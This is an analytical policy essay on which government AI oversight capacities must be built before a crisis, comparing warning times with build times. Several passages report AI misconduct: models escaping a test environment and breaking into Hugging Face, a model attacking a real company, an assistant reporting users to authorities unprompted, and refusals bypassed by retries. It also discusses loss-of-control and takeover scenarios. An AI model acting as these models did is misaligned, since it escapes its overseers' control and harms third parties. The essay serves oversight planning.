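# Which AI Oversight Capacities Must Exist Before a Crisis

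## The question and the terms it needs

Governments and AI companies oversee advanced AI systems by testing them, protecting them from theft, tracking the computers that run them, sharing reports of accidents and, if necessary, ordering a halt. Officials can build some of the capacities this requires in days, but others take years. Suppose a government learns on a Friday that a new AI model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. By Monday, someone must check the claim, find out where the model is running, make sure nobody has copied it, warn whoever else needs to know, and determine whether the law allows an order to shut it down. Which of the capacities needed for this could the government create over the weekend, and which must already exist?

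Oversight capacity means the people, equipment, records, legal powers and working relationships that let someone inside or outside an AI company detect a danger and act on it. A crisis is a period in which serious harm from AI is under way or close, and people must decide faster than normal procedure allows. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system slipping out of control should trigger an emergency response, so in practice a crisis probably starts when someone with authority decides to treat the situation as one.

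### What governments oversee, and who holds it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, so the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, when it could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes, and newer models have since passed it. Those figures come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report counted five leading US developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

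Training a model produces a very large set of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a thief may benefit from the data, computing and research that went into it for a tiny fraction of what they cost. Most leading US developers keep their best weights secret. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can never take back.

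Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, often counted in operations. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. CNAS put the US share of the world's compute at 74.4 percent and found that almost 94 percent of US compute is privately owned, so private owners in the US hold about 70 percent of the world total.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but two government bodies also do it, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which had become CAISSI by October 2026). Tests before release do not always predict what a model does afterwards, according to CADE's summary of an international scientific review, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

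A few companies hold most of the relevant information because they own the weights, run the tests, and employ the researchers who see a new ability first. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) reports that, as of early 2026, the models in use inside the companies were about two months ahead of the public ones, and that the US government often learned of serious incidents only when a company chose to disclose them.

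Disclosing voluntarily can hurt a developer. Anthropic drew criticism for revealing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or the press. Other developers' models did the same in similar tests. CNAS relays a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability.

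Sometimes the company does not know either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out of a test environment for a second time until another firm, Hugging Face, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Better access to OpenAI's knowledge would not have alerted a government before that disclosure.

### Three kinds of crisis

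A crisis can begin when people steal a model or misuse one they can already access. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) presents three main scenarios for the US government, and two are of this kind. In one, a developer has paused work on its strongest model because it lacks safeguards when a foreign power, probably with an insider's help, steals the weights and starts building on them. In the other, a company publishes a model's weights because its safeguards did well in testing. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards, and the model begins helping people make biological weapons and buy the materials without triggering the usual checks. Nobody can recover the weights in either scenario, so the paper's advice for both is almost entirely about prevention. By contrast, the capabilities that *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026)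 lists from a RAND exercise on an AI-enabled biological crisis include monitoring how such models spread and detecting outbreaks early.

An AI system can also act outside human control without a thief or terrorist behind it. Definitions of this loss of control differ. Somani and colleagues define it as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in referring to systems that operate outside anyone's control, and notes that very little work addresses what to do once that has happened. Apollo Research complains in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term, although legislators have already begun writing it into bills.

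The Hugging Face incident shows why the wording matters, because oversight clearly failed but the damage fell well short of a crisis. OpenAI had set a hacking challenge in a closed environment for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), a more capable, unreleased model. Without human direction, the models found unknown software flaws, worked their way to a computer with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face stored the answers, and broke in with stolen passwords and further new flaws. They reached only limited internal data and service credentials, and Hugging Face repaired the holes. Meta and Anthropic disclosed related cases, which they traced to a contractor that had mistakenly left test systems connected to the internet. One Meta model, told to attack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website had the same name.

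The remaining kind is a sudden jump in capability. Wasil and colleagues imagine a model that makes AI research ten times faster, when its predecessor made it only two or three times faster. The company lets the model take over more and more of the work, and within days or months it far surpasses the best human scientists. They classify the scenario as loss of control, which is how it ends. Its early stage deserves its own name, because at that point there is no victim, attacker or broken system, only a test score or a worried employee. Experts can be badly wrong about when such a jump will come. In a survey cited by CNAS, most expert virologists thought that no AI model would beat a top virology team on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94 percent of experts on that test and matching the best.

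These kinds overlap, and officials may not know at first which they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a RAND exercise built around that uncertainty, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched it and are spreading worldwide. In the first round, the players favoured one of two incompatible responses, depending on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they wanted a forceful response that would also head off a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks.

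### What counts as a capacity

A capacity is something that works when someone calls on it. The many plans, policy documents and legal mandates that governments produce do not guarantee one. The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, for example, dates from 2016 and went eight years without substantive revision, while the threats it dealt with changed a great deal. Officials circulated a draft update in late 2024 but had not completed it by November 2025. The United States had a plan throughout this period, but it is unclear how much it would have helped in a crisis.

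CAISI has the same gap between its mandate and its capacity. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It received between $10 million and $20 million that fiscal year. CNAS estimated that the work required $59.2 million a year, and in July 2026 it still put CAISI's annual appropriation at roughly $10 million. The right figure is debatable, but hiring staff, acquiring equipment and earning companies' trust all take longer than signing a mandate.

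Companies' published policies need the same caution. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities. The following year it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish a brief description of the model until three weeks after the launch, or a fuller safety evaluation until more than a month after the launch.

Laws and written plans are still useful, because legal powers are part of oversight capacity by definition and a good plan tells people whom to call. The players in the RAND exercise asked for both a detailed response plan and the ability to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down. They thought the United States had neither.

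### Where the question came from

In their July 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues drew on fields that prepare for threats whose timing and form are unknown, such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. Their method has five steps. They pick a threat, write a plausible scenario for it, ask how the government would notice it, ask how the government could prevent the harm or respond to it, and then look for gaps.

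They found gaps at every stage. A federal order then in force required developers to report the results of safety tests, but if an engineer discovered a dangerous ability outside a formal test, the company had no duty to tell anyone. A junior official who heard of it might not know where to report it, and a senior one might not see why an AI that speeds up AI research is a security matter. Their ten recommendations include regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by trained people, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, an emergency preparedness office, plans with agreed triggers, drills, and protection for model weights before sufficiently capable systems exist.

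The paper considers a version of the Friday question. It proposes that in the first 48 hours after signs of a runaway research system, the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights and gather experts. It adds that officials may need some things in advance, such as the locations of the major data centres and the ability to shut one down quickly. It does not estimate how long any of its ten measures would take to put in place. It calls its scenarios plausible but does not claim to know how likely they are. Its assurance that governments can prepare "without affecting innovation" seems too optimistic, since resident inspectors and sealed-off data centres would surely burden developers to some degree.

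CNAS addressed the subject in November 2025 and was much more concerned about harming innovation. It asked the federal government for situational awareness (knowing what new models can do), policy agility (being able to change rules quickly) and incident response. It warned against heavy regulation of speculative risks. It also opposed a wait-and-see approach, arguing that effective defences take time to develop and that many of them, such as stronger protection for power grids or against disease, lie outside AI.

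RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that a common finding across RAND's research on advanced AI is that the tools and plans a crisis would need "must be developed long before that crisis arrives". Exercises like the one about rogue agents are part of the support for this finding, but they have limits. According to the report's table, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. A two-hour game can reveal what people lack when they need it, but not how long it would take to build.

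The concern extends beyond the United States. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and other experts from several countries called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. A year later, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

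### The five capacities

Five capacities cover most of what the official in the Friday story would reach for:

- security that keeps model weights from thieves
- knowledge of where the computing power is and what people use it for
- teams that can test advanced models
- channels for reporting incidents and sharing news of them
- legal powers, together with practice in deciding when to use them

Versions of these appear repeatedly in the proposals. Somani and colleagues ask for compute tracking, better tests, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, stronger security for model weights and regular training exercises. In its report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, calls for incident reporting, whistleblower protection, clear roles set by the White House and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since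 the writers belong to a small field and cite one another.

A better reason for choosing these five capacities is that they depend on such different things. Securing weights is largely engineering. Knowing about compute depends on records, testing depends on people with scarce skills, and reporting depends on trust between organisations. Ordering a shutdown depends on law and the courage to act. There is no reason to expect all five to have the same lead time, which is the time from deciding to build a capacity until it works.

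The players in the RAND exercise also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, and weapons to use against it. These would help a country survive or end an AI disaster, but they do little to reveal a model's dangers beforehand, so they fall outside oversight as defined here. A private line to Beijing, which the players also requested, comes closer to qualifying because it may be needed to share news of an incident.

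## How to tell whether a capacity can wait for the crisis

Officials can safely wait to build a capacity only if they can finish building it between accepting a warning and needing it. That interval is the warning time, and the time it takes to build the capacity is the lead time. Money and political priority usually shorten the lead time. The minimum lead time is how long building would take if both were unlimited.

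### Comparing warning time with lead time

The argument for starting early has three premises:

1. A crisis gives a warning time, W.
2. The capacity has a minimum lead time, L, that money cannot shorten.
3. A capacity that arrives after the moment of need is worth much less than one that arrives before it.

If L exceeds W, a government that waits for the warning will get the capacity L − W too late. To have it in time, the government must start at least that long before the warning. The third premise is weaker for a long crisis, since a vaccine that arrives halfway through an epidemic still saves lives.

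Nobody knows the warning time, W, beforehand, so in practice the test uses P(W < L), the chance that the warning will be shorter than the time needed to build the capacity, L. If a government does the slow parts in advance and keeps the capacity in reserve, it needs only the activation time, A, and the chance of being late drops to P(W < A). The improvement is P(A ≤ W < L), the chance of a crisis that gives enough warning to activate a prepared capacity but too little to build one from nothing. When the warning is shorter than A, only a standing capacity, which is already staffed and running, will be ready.

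Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose officials get nine months' warning and want a capacity that takes 18 months to build at the normal pace, or 12 months if rushed. In the last column of the table, the warning is instead equally likely to be 3, 9, 15 or 24 months.

| What the government does | Ready after the warning | With 9 months' warning | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then builds at the normal pace | 18 months | 9 months late | 3 in 4 |
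| Waits, then builds as fast as possible | 12 months | 3 months late | 2 in 4 |
| Does the slow parts early and holds the rest in reserve | 6 months | 3 months to spare | 1 in 4 |

A 12-month build that waited for a warning would come too late half the time, even though the four warnings average almost 13 months. Six months is also the activation time under discussion for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

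### What money cannot speed up

Some steps must happen in order. An agency needs a budget before it can hire testers, and must hire them before it can train them. Builders of a secure data centre need land and a power connection before they can install machines, and inspectors cannot look for leaks until the machines are running. Engineers must design a chip before a factory can spend months making the first batch, and if testing reveals a flaw, they must repeat much of the cycle. The minimum lead time is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, so adding staff to steps outside that chain saves no time.

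Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding people can fail to speed up even work that looks divisible. Twice as many people can reap a field in half the time because they barely need to talk to each other. In a team of programmers, the number of pairs who may have to coordinate grows as n(n − 1)/2, from three pairs in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten. Newcomers also need training, which only the people already doing the work can provide.

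Brooks imagines three people who have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends the third month training them, only two people do planned work that month. Five people then face more than seven person-months of work with one month left, and they finish about as late as the original three would have. Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," a law he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification.

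Brooks's law is about adding people to late projects, so it does not show that a large team would be slow if it started early, and Brooks argued mainly from experience and schematic curves. But it fits an emergency well, because an evaluation unit that triples its staff in the first week of a crisis has to take its best people off the crisis to train the new hires. Brooks also reckoned that writing code should take only a sixth of a software schedule, with a third for planning and half for testing. On those proportions, an AI that wrote code instantly would shorten the schedule by only a sixth. The proportions are fifty years old, though, and AI can now help with planning and testing too.

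Skill and trust are slow to build for a different reason. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), the management scholars Dierickx and Cool wanted to explain why a company often can't catch up with a rival by spending more. They compare know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending is the flow from the tap, which a company can change at once, but the water level takes time to rise. Rushing wastes effort, which they call time compression diseconomies. A student may learn less in a one-year business degree than in a two-year one, even if every input except time is doubled. They also cite earlier empirical work suggesting that steady research spending adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long.

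This claim is about diminishing returns, so it doesn't set a hard minimum. A government in a hurry can still get some of the skill sooner by overpaying for it. Trust comes closer to having a hard minimum, because a developer that shows government testers an unreleased model relies on their record of keeping secrets, which nobody can buy. Dierickx and Cool caution that many assets do not behave in these ways, so we can't assume that every oversight capacity does. A later restatement, *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018), focuses on the productivity, cycle time and absorption constraints of the process. A new testing unit could easily run into absorption constraints by hiring people faster than it can train them.

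Know-how also goes out of date, so a reserve needs upkeep, and in AI it may need a lot. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in spring 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking tests on every attempt. A government that had put those tests into storage in 2025 would have found them too easy to measure the new model's ability.

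Binding rules take a long time to make. A US agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. Emergency orders are much faster. In June 2026, less than two weeks after an executive order began a voluntary review process for new models, the US administration banned worldwide access to Mythos. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), doubt that an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority will reliably make anyone safer, and they think the government cannot improvise standards and evaluation methods at the last minute. Somebody therefore needs to work out before a crisis when an emergency order is justified, even if the order itself can be written in a day.

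### Software patches and biological defences

Anthropic's Mythos model was good enough at hacking to threaten critical infrastructure, but it was a fairly easy case. Anthropic gave some defenders early access, and firms such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been all these defenders needed. They contrast this with biological threats, for which defences include vaccines, pathogen surveillance, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment. A software company can write a fix and send it to every user over the internet. A vaccine developer has to wait for cells to grow and for trial participants to develop immunity, then make and distribute physical doses. If a crisis came with six months' warning, most patching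 could wait until then, but a new vaccine programme would have to start earlier.

However, the few weeks that patching takes are an activation time. Mozilla already had engineers who knew the code, systems for testing changes and a way to update users' browsers automatically. A company with none of these would need far longer. The Mythos episode therefore shows that a well-maintained capacity can respond quickly, but not that building cyber defence can wait for the crisis.

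A fix also has to reach users before it can protect them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore show attackers where the hole is while users are still exposed. Hospital equipment and industrial controllers may go much longer without an update than a browser does, and if nobody can update a machine, the relevant lead time is how long it takes to replace it.

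Some biological defences are fast. An official can ship masks from a warehouse in days if somebody bought them earlier, although buying them during a pandemic takes longer. The contrast between weeks and years fairly summarizes typical cases, but each measure needs its own lead-time test.

### Quick to build, but too late in a crisis

Logging should usually start before a crisis, even though an administrator can switch it on in a day. Investigators will usually need to know what happened earlier, and a log contains nothing from before it was switched on. The lead-time test alone is therefore not enough to decide whether logging can wait. The same is true of baselines, the records of normal behaviour that let people recognise abnormal behaviour. If a useful baseline must cover a year, its real lead time is that year plus the day it takes to start recording.

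Some baselines can be rebuilt afterwards, so it is harder to judge whether they can wait than it is for logs. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones (models whose weights the developer keeps private) at hacking. UK AISI could tell that the gap had narrowed because it had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Without those earlier measurements, it could have recovered part of the record by testing the 2025 open-weight models later, since their weights are still available. Closed models are harder to test later because their developers can withdraw them. No later test can recover the information in logs, such as which accounts used a model last March or what they asked it for.

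Protection against an irreversible loss has to be in place before a crisis, even if it could be installed quickly. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, better security protects only future models. Publishing weights is also irreversible. UK AISI notes that the developer also loses the ability to monitor use or ban users, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. One model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

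Stolen weights lose their commercial value quickly. Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier, so a thief's advantage over people using free models might last only a few months. The danger of misuse fades much more slowly, if at all. A model that can help someone make a pathogen this year can still do so next year, unless defences have improved.

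Leicht and Phillips-Robins point to a similar problem with advanced chips, which the seller may be unable to get back once they are exported. But any one shipment soon becomes a small share of total AI computing capacity, because the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Export controls that start late can therefore still limit most of the chips that will ever exist, whereas protecting a model after it has escaped does nothing.

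A crisis can also tie up the people needed to build a capacity. In October 2026, so many critical software flaws came to light that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber first responders were under strain. These responders would have to train any reinforcements, as Brooks's example assumes. If they are busy, L grows as W runs out, and an estimate of L made in calm times will be too low.

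Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into fixing the internet. That reading is reasonable, and it complicates any simple claim that crises drain capacity, because they also free up money and bring in volunteers. The net effect probably depends on what is scarce. A government short of money may build capacity faster in a crisis, while one short of experienced responders will build it more slowly.

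Computing power and companies' willingness to share information can also run short. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials cited a shortage of computing power as one reason when the White House reportedly held up wider access to Mythos. They also worry that executives who find a dangerous biological ability in their next model might hesitate to tell a government that has just responded to another warning with a ban, if nothing forces them to disclose it.

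### How much warning frontier AI gives

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that warning times can be short and that well-informed people have overestimated them. UK AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long the same tasks would take a human expert. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months or faster. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

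Such revisions can change the test's result. If models are k doublings away from a dangerous level and each doubling takes d months, the trend implies k × d months' notice. Three doublings take 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. An 18-month build that could have waited in December would already have been late in February, even though neither the danger level nor the build time had changed.

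UK AISI describes several limits to these measurements. The tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those times come from actual human attempts. The recent models did so well that the tests can no longer measure their upper limit. UK AISI could not say whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, and it does not offer its curve as a prediction. The acceleration before those models is better supported, because the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

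Anthropic estimated warning time more directly when it announced Mythos in April 2026, saying it expected another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. No earlier model had completed it. A defender who had planned around even the low end of Anthropic's range would have been months late.

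For dangers that grow when anyone can download a model, the time by which open-weight models lag closed ones gives another estimate of W. UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. The lag appears longer for hacking than for general ability. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three. On hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM 5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3 and also found it well below the newest closed models at hacking (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). General scores may therefore understate the time that cyber defenders have.

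These gaps are measured from a closed model's public release. Someone who learned of the model while it was still internal might gain roughly another two months, based on CNAS's estimate of how far internal models run ahead, for a total of five to nine months. That is enough time for patching and, in many cases, for activating a reserve that takes six months, but not for a 12-month build. The estimate covers only one route, and the gap gives no warning if somebody steals the weights or the danger arises inside the developer's own systems.

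The best-known forecasts of a sudden jump in capability come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had not changed much. They changed sharply on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a good deal. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

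In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, then about 28 months away. When the November forecast appeared, the end of 2027 was less than 14 months away. The forecast changed mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, on how fast Anthropic was progressing. The forecasters inferred from it that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

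The forecasters published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their new date depends heavily on one report about one company, and it could change again. For the lead-time test, the size of the change may matter more than the date. If careful forecasters can cut their estimate of the expected warning by about a year in under three months, the plausible range for W is wide, and a capacity that takes 12 to 18 months to build has a substantial chance of being late.

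### Whether gradual progress gives enough notice

One objection, which has some merit, is that AI progress is gradual enough to give governments ample notice. UK AISI's measurements followed a fairly steady trend until the spring of 2026, and open-weight models mostly repeat what closed models did months before. Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. A government that waits and watches the trends can build for the threat that appears and avoid the costs of building early for one that never does.

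But steady growth can still be fast. When an ability doubles at regular intervals, models at half the dangerous level are only one doubling away from it. At UK AISI's February rate, that doubling takes 4.7 months. A minister who saw that models had taken years to get halfway might assume that years remained.

The larger difficulty is that people dispute warnings, and W starts only when decision-makers accept one. If N is the time from the first sign of danger to the moment of need, and D is the time spent arguing about it, then W = N − D. With 24 months' notice and 15 months of argument, W is nine months, as in the worked example. Gradual progress may lengthen D, because no single day's news is enough to make people change their minds.

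METR's report shows how an honest dispute can arise. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the combined test score of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the specific evidence for this. METR also attributed about 80 percent of the recent speed-up to AI itself, but acknowledged that this figure was a guess. An official could reasonably ask for more evidence before spending billions.

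Experts disagreed about what it meant. By mid-November, some were publicly retracting their longer estimates, as Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz relays a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also has a section on the many sceptics. A government that waits for these people to agree may use up most of its time to prepare.

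Politics can lengthen the argument further. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe how investor Marc Andreessen and former White House AI adviser David Sacks dismissed most such dangers as hypothetical. Sacks conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were more real, but by then Mythos existed. That may have been soon enough for companies that could patch their software in weeks. But if officials wait for an equally convincing demonstration of a model's biological abilities, they will only then be starting work on defences that take years.

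Governments could shorten D by agreeing in advance which test results will start a build. Officials would then check whether a result had occurred, instead of arguing from scratch about what it meant. They would still have to choose the threshold while they disagreed about the danger, and if they set it too low, they would commit money to false alarms.

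## Emergencies in which capacity could not be expanded in time

Some past emergencies show roughly how short lead times can be, because the people in charge accepted that the danger was real and would pay almost anything to end it. The four cases here concern coronavirus tests; protective equipment and contact tracing; a blown-out oil well; and artillery shells. None gives an exact figure, because officials made avoidable mistakes that lengthened the delays and sometimes saved time by accepting poor quality. But each shows which step was still unfinished after extra spending had sped up the rest.

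### Coronavirus tests in the United States and South Korea

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and both authorised their first test kit on 4 February. By the end of February, South Korea had authorised three kits and was using them in private hospitals, while many American public health laboratories still had no working test.

In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) traditionally makes the first test for a new disease. One of its laboratories designs the test and checks a small batch. The CDC then needs an emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the kits can go to state and local laboratories. The CDC began work in mid-January and started shipping kits in February. Within days, some laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to pass the initial checks.

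*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that the lead laboratory had no written procedures for developing a test kit and that the CDC had no established process for giving it more staff and space. When the response grew to involve the whole agency, a gap opened in the oversight of the laboratory's work. The CDC also lacked agency-wide systems for controlling laboratory quality and documents. Despite its title, the audit concluded only that these weaknesses may have contributed to the failure. The CDC released a working kit in late February 2020, less than two months after China published the virus's genome.

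That is quick for a new diagnostic test. According to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost to test quality'*, the eventual remedy was simple, and at the end of February the FDA told laboratories they could leave out the faulty ingredients. The fault did so much damage because for weeks the country had no authorised alternative. University and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency rules required FDA authorisation first, and the agency did not relax that requirement until 29 February. Many poor tests then reached the market and gave people wrong results. Approval therefore limited how fast testing could expand, and rushing it in the middle of the crisis made testing less accurate.

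South Korea had been through a similar failure five years earlier. In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) into the country, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Korean companies could already make advanced test kits, as the head of the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine explained in Inquirer News' *'Experience from MERS made Korea's COVID-19 test kits possible'*, but the government was slow to approve them.

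After MERS, the government created an emergency authorisation procedure, set up a division to manage laboratory diagnosis, and worked closely with the laboratory profession. Choi reported in *New Coronavirus Testing at Private Hospitals from the 7th* that officials had already used the procedure in 2016 to authorise MERS and Zika tests. In February 2020 they used it to approve a commercial COVID-19 kit meant for private medical institutions, followed by a second manufacturer's kit eight days later and a third on 27 February.

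Korean regulators still vetted testing products. By May, they had authorised six of the 64 submitted, according to the drug ministry's press release *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (MFDS, 2020). Supply also kept up with demand. Korea Biomedical Review reported in March that manufacturers had produced enough kits to screen 522,770 people, and that more than a quarter of that supply was still in stock. By 23 March, the country had done about 338,000 tests and was running 15,000 to 20,000 a day in national laboratories and 95 non-governmental ones.

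Two countries are a small sample, and these two differed in many ways besides their testing laws. South Korea is much smaller, and its large early outbreak made testing more urgent. The shared dates still make the comparison unusually informative. The US had its first kit on time but was late with its second, because it had to work out in February 2020 how to bring in private manufacturers and laboratories, which South Korea had already done. A government that relied on a single set of tests for dangerous AI models would be vulnerable to the same kind of delay if those tests turned out to be faulty.

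### Protective equipment and contact tracing in Britain

Britain also had a reliable test in January 2020. But it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the official inquiry's report on testing. In February, the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England, the agency then in charge, could cope with five cases a week, which meant isolating about 800 contacts. They thought it might manage 50 a week. On 12 March the government stopped testing and tracing in the community, so policymakers had little data on how the virus was spreading just as cases began to rise rapidly.

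Spending then expanded testing capacity quickly. The health department took over testing in mid-March and by the end of April reported more than 100,000 tests a day, although it reached that figure partly by counting posted kits that had not yet been used. A new organisation, NHS Test and Trace, started work on 28 May, 11 weeks after community testing had stopped. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the inquiry's volume on emergency purchasing, puts the cost of Test and Trace at more than £25 billion.

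Contact tracers were easy to hire. In *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that contracts worth up to £720 million had supplied 18,000 call handlers and 3,000 health professionals. In mid-June, the call handlers were busy for about 1 percent of their paid time. The links between the national system, the laboratories and local health teams were not yet good enough to keep them occupied. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), the UK's local public health directors say they found it very hard to monitor the effect of their measures because they had poor access to real-time data. They want health services and councils to routinely share data down to postcode level. They also want more funding, so they are not neutral, but the inquiry reached a similar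 conclusion about data.

Having money does not guarantee that a country can buy protective equipment in time. Britain entered the COVID-19 pandemic with a stockpile of masks, gowns and gloves, and contracts with suppliers who had promised to deliver more in an emergency, but both failed. Planners had designed the stockpile for hospitals treating patients with symptoms during 15 weeks of influenza. The first wave of COVID-19 lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the virus, and care homes also needed protection.

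Much of the stock was also out of date. England held 3.8 million high-grade masks in January 2020, and officials expected only about a third of them to be usable by April. Wales had none that were in date. In October 2019, England's stocks of aprons and gloves were less than a quarter of their targets. Officials had told the health secretary, Matt Hancock, that Britain's pandemic preparations were world-leading, and he did not learn the details until he asked in February 2020.

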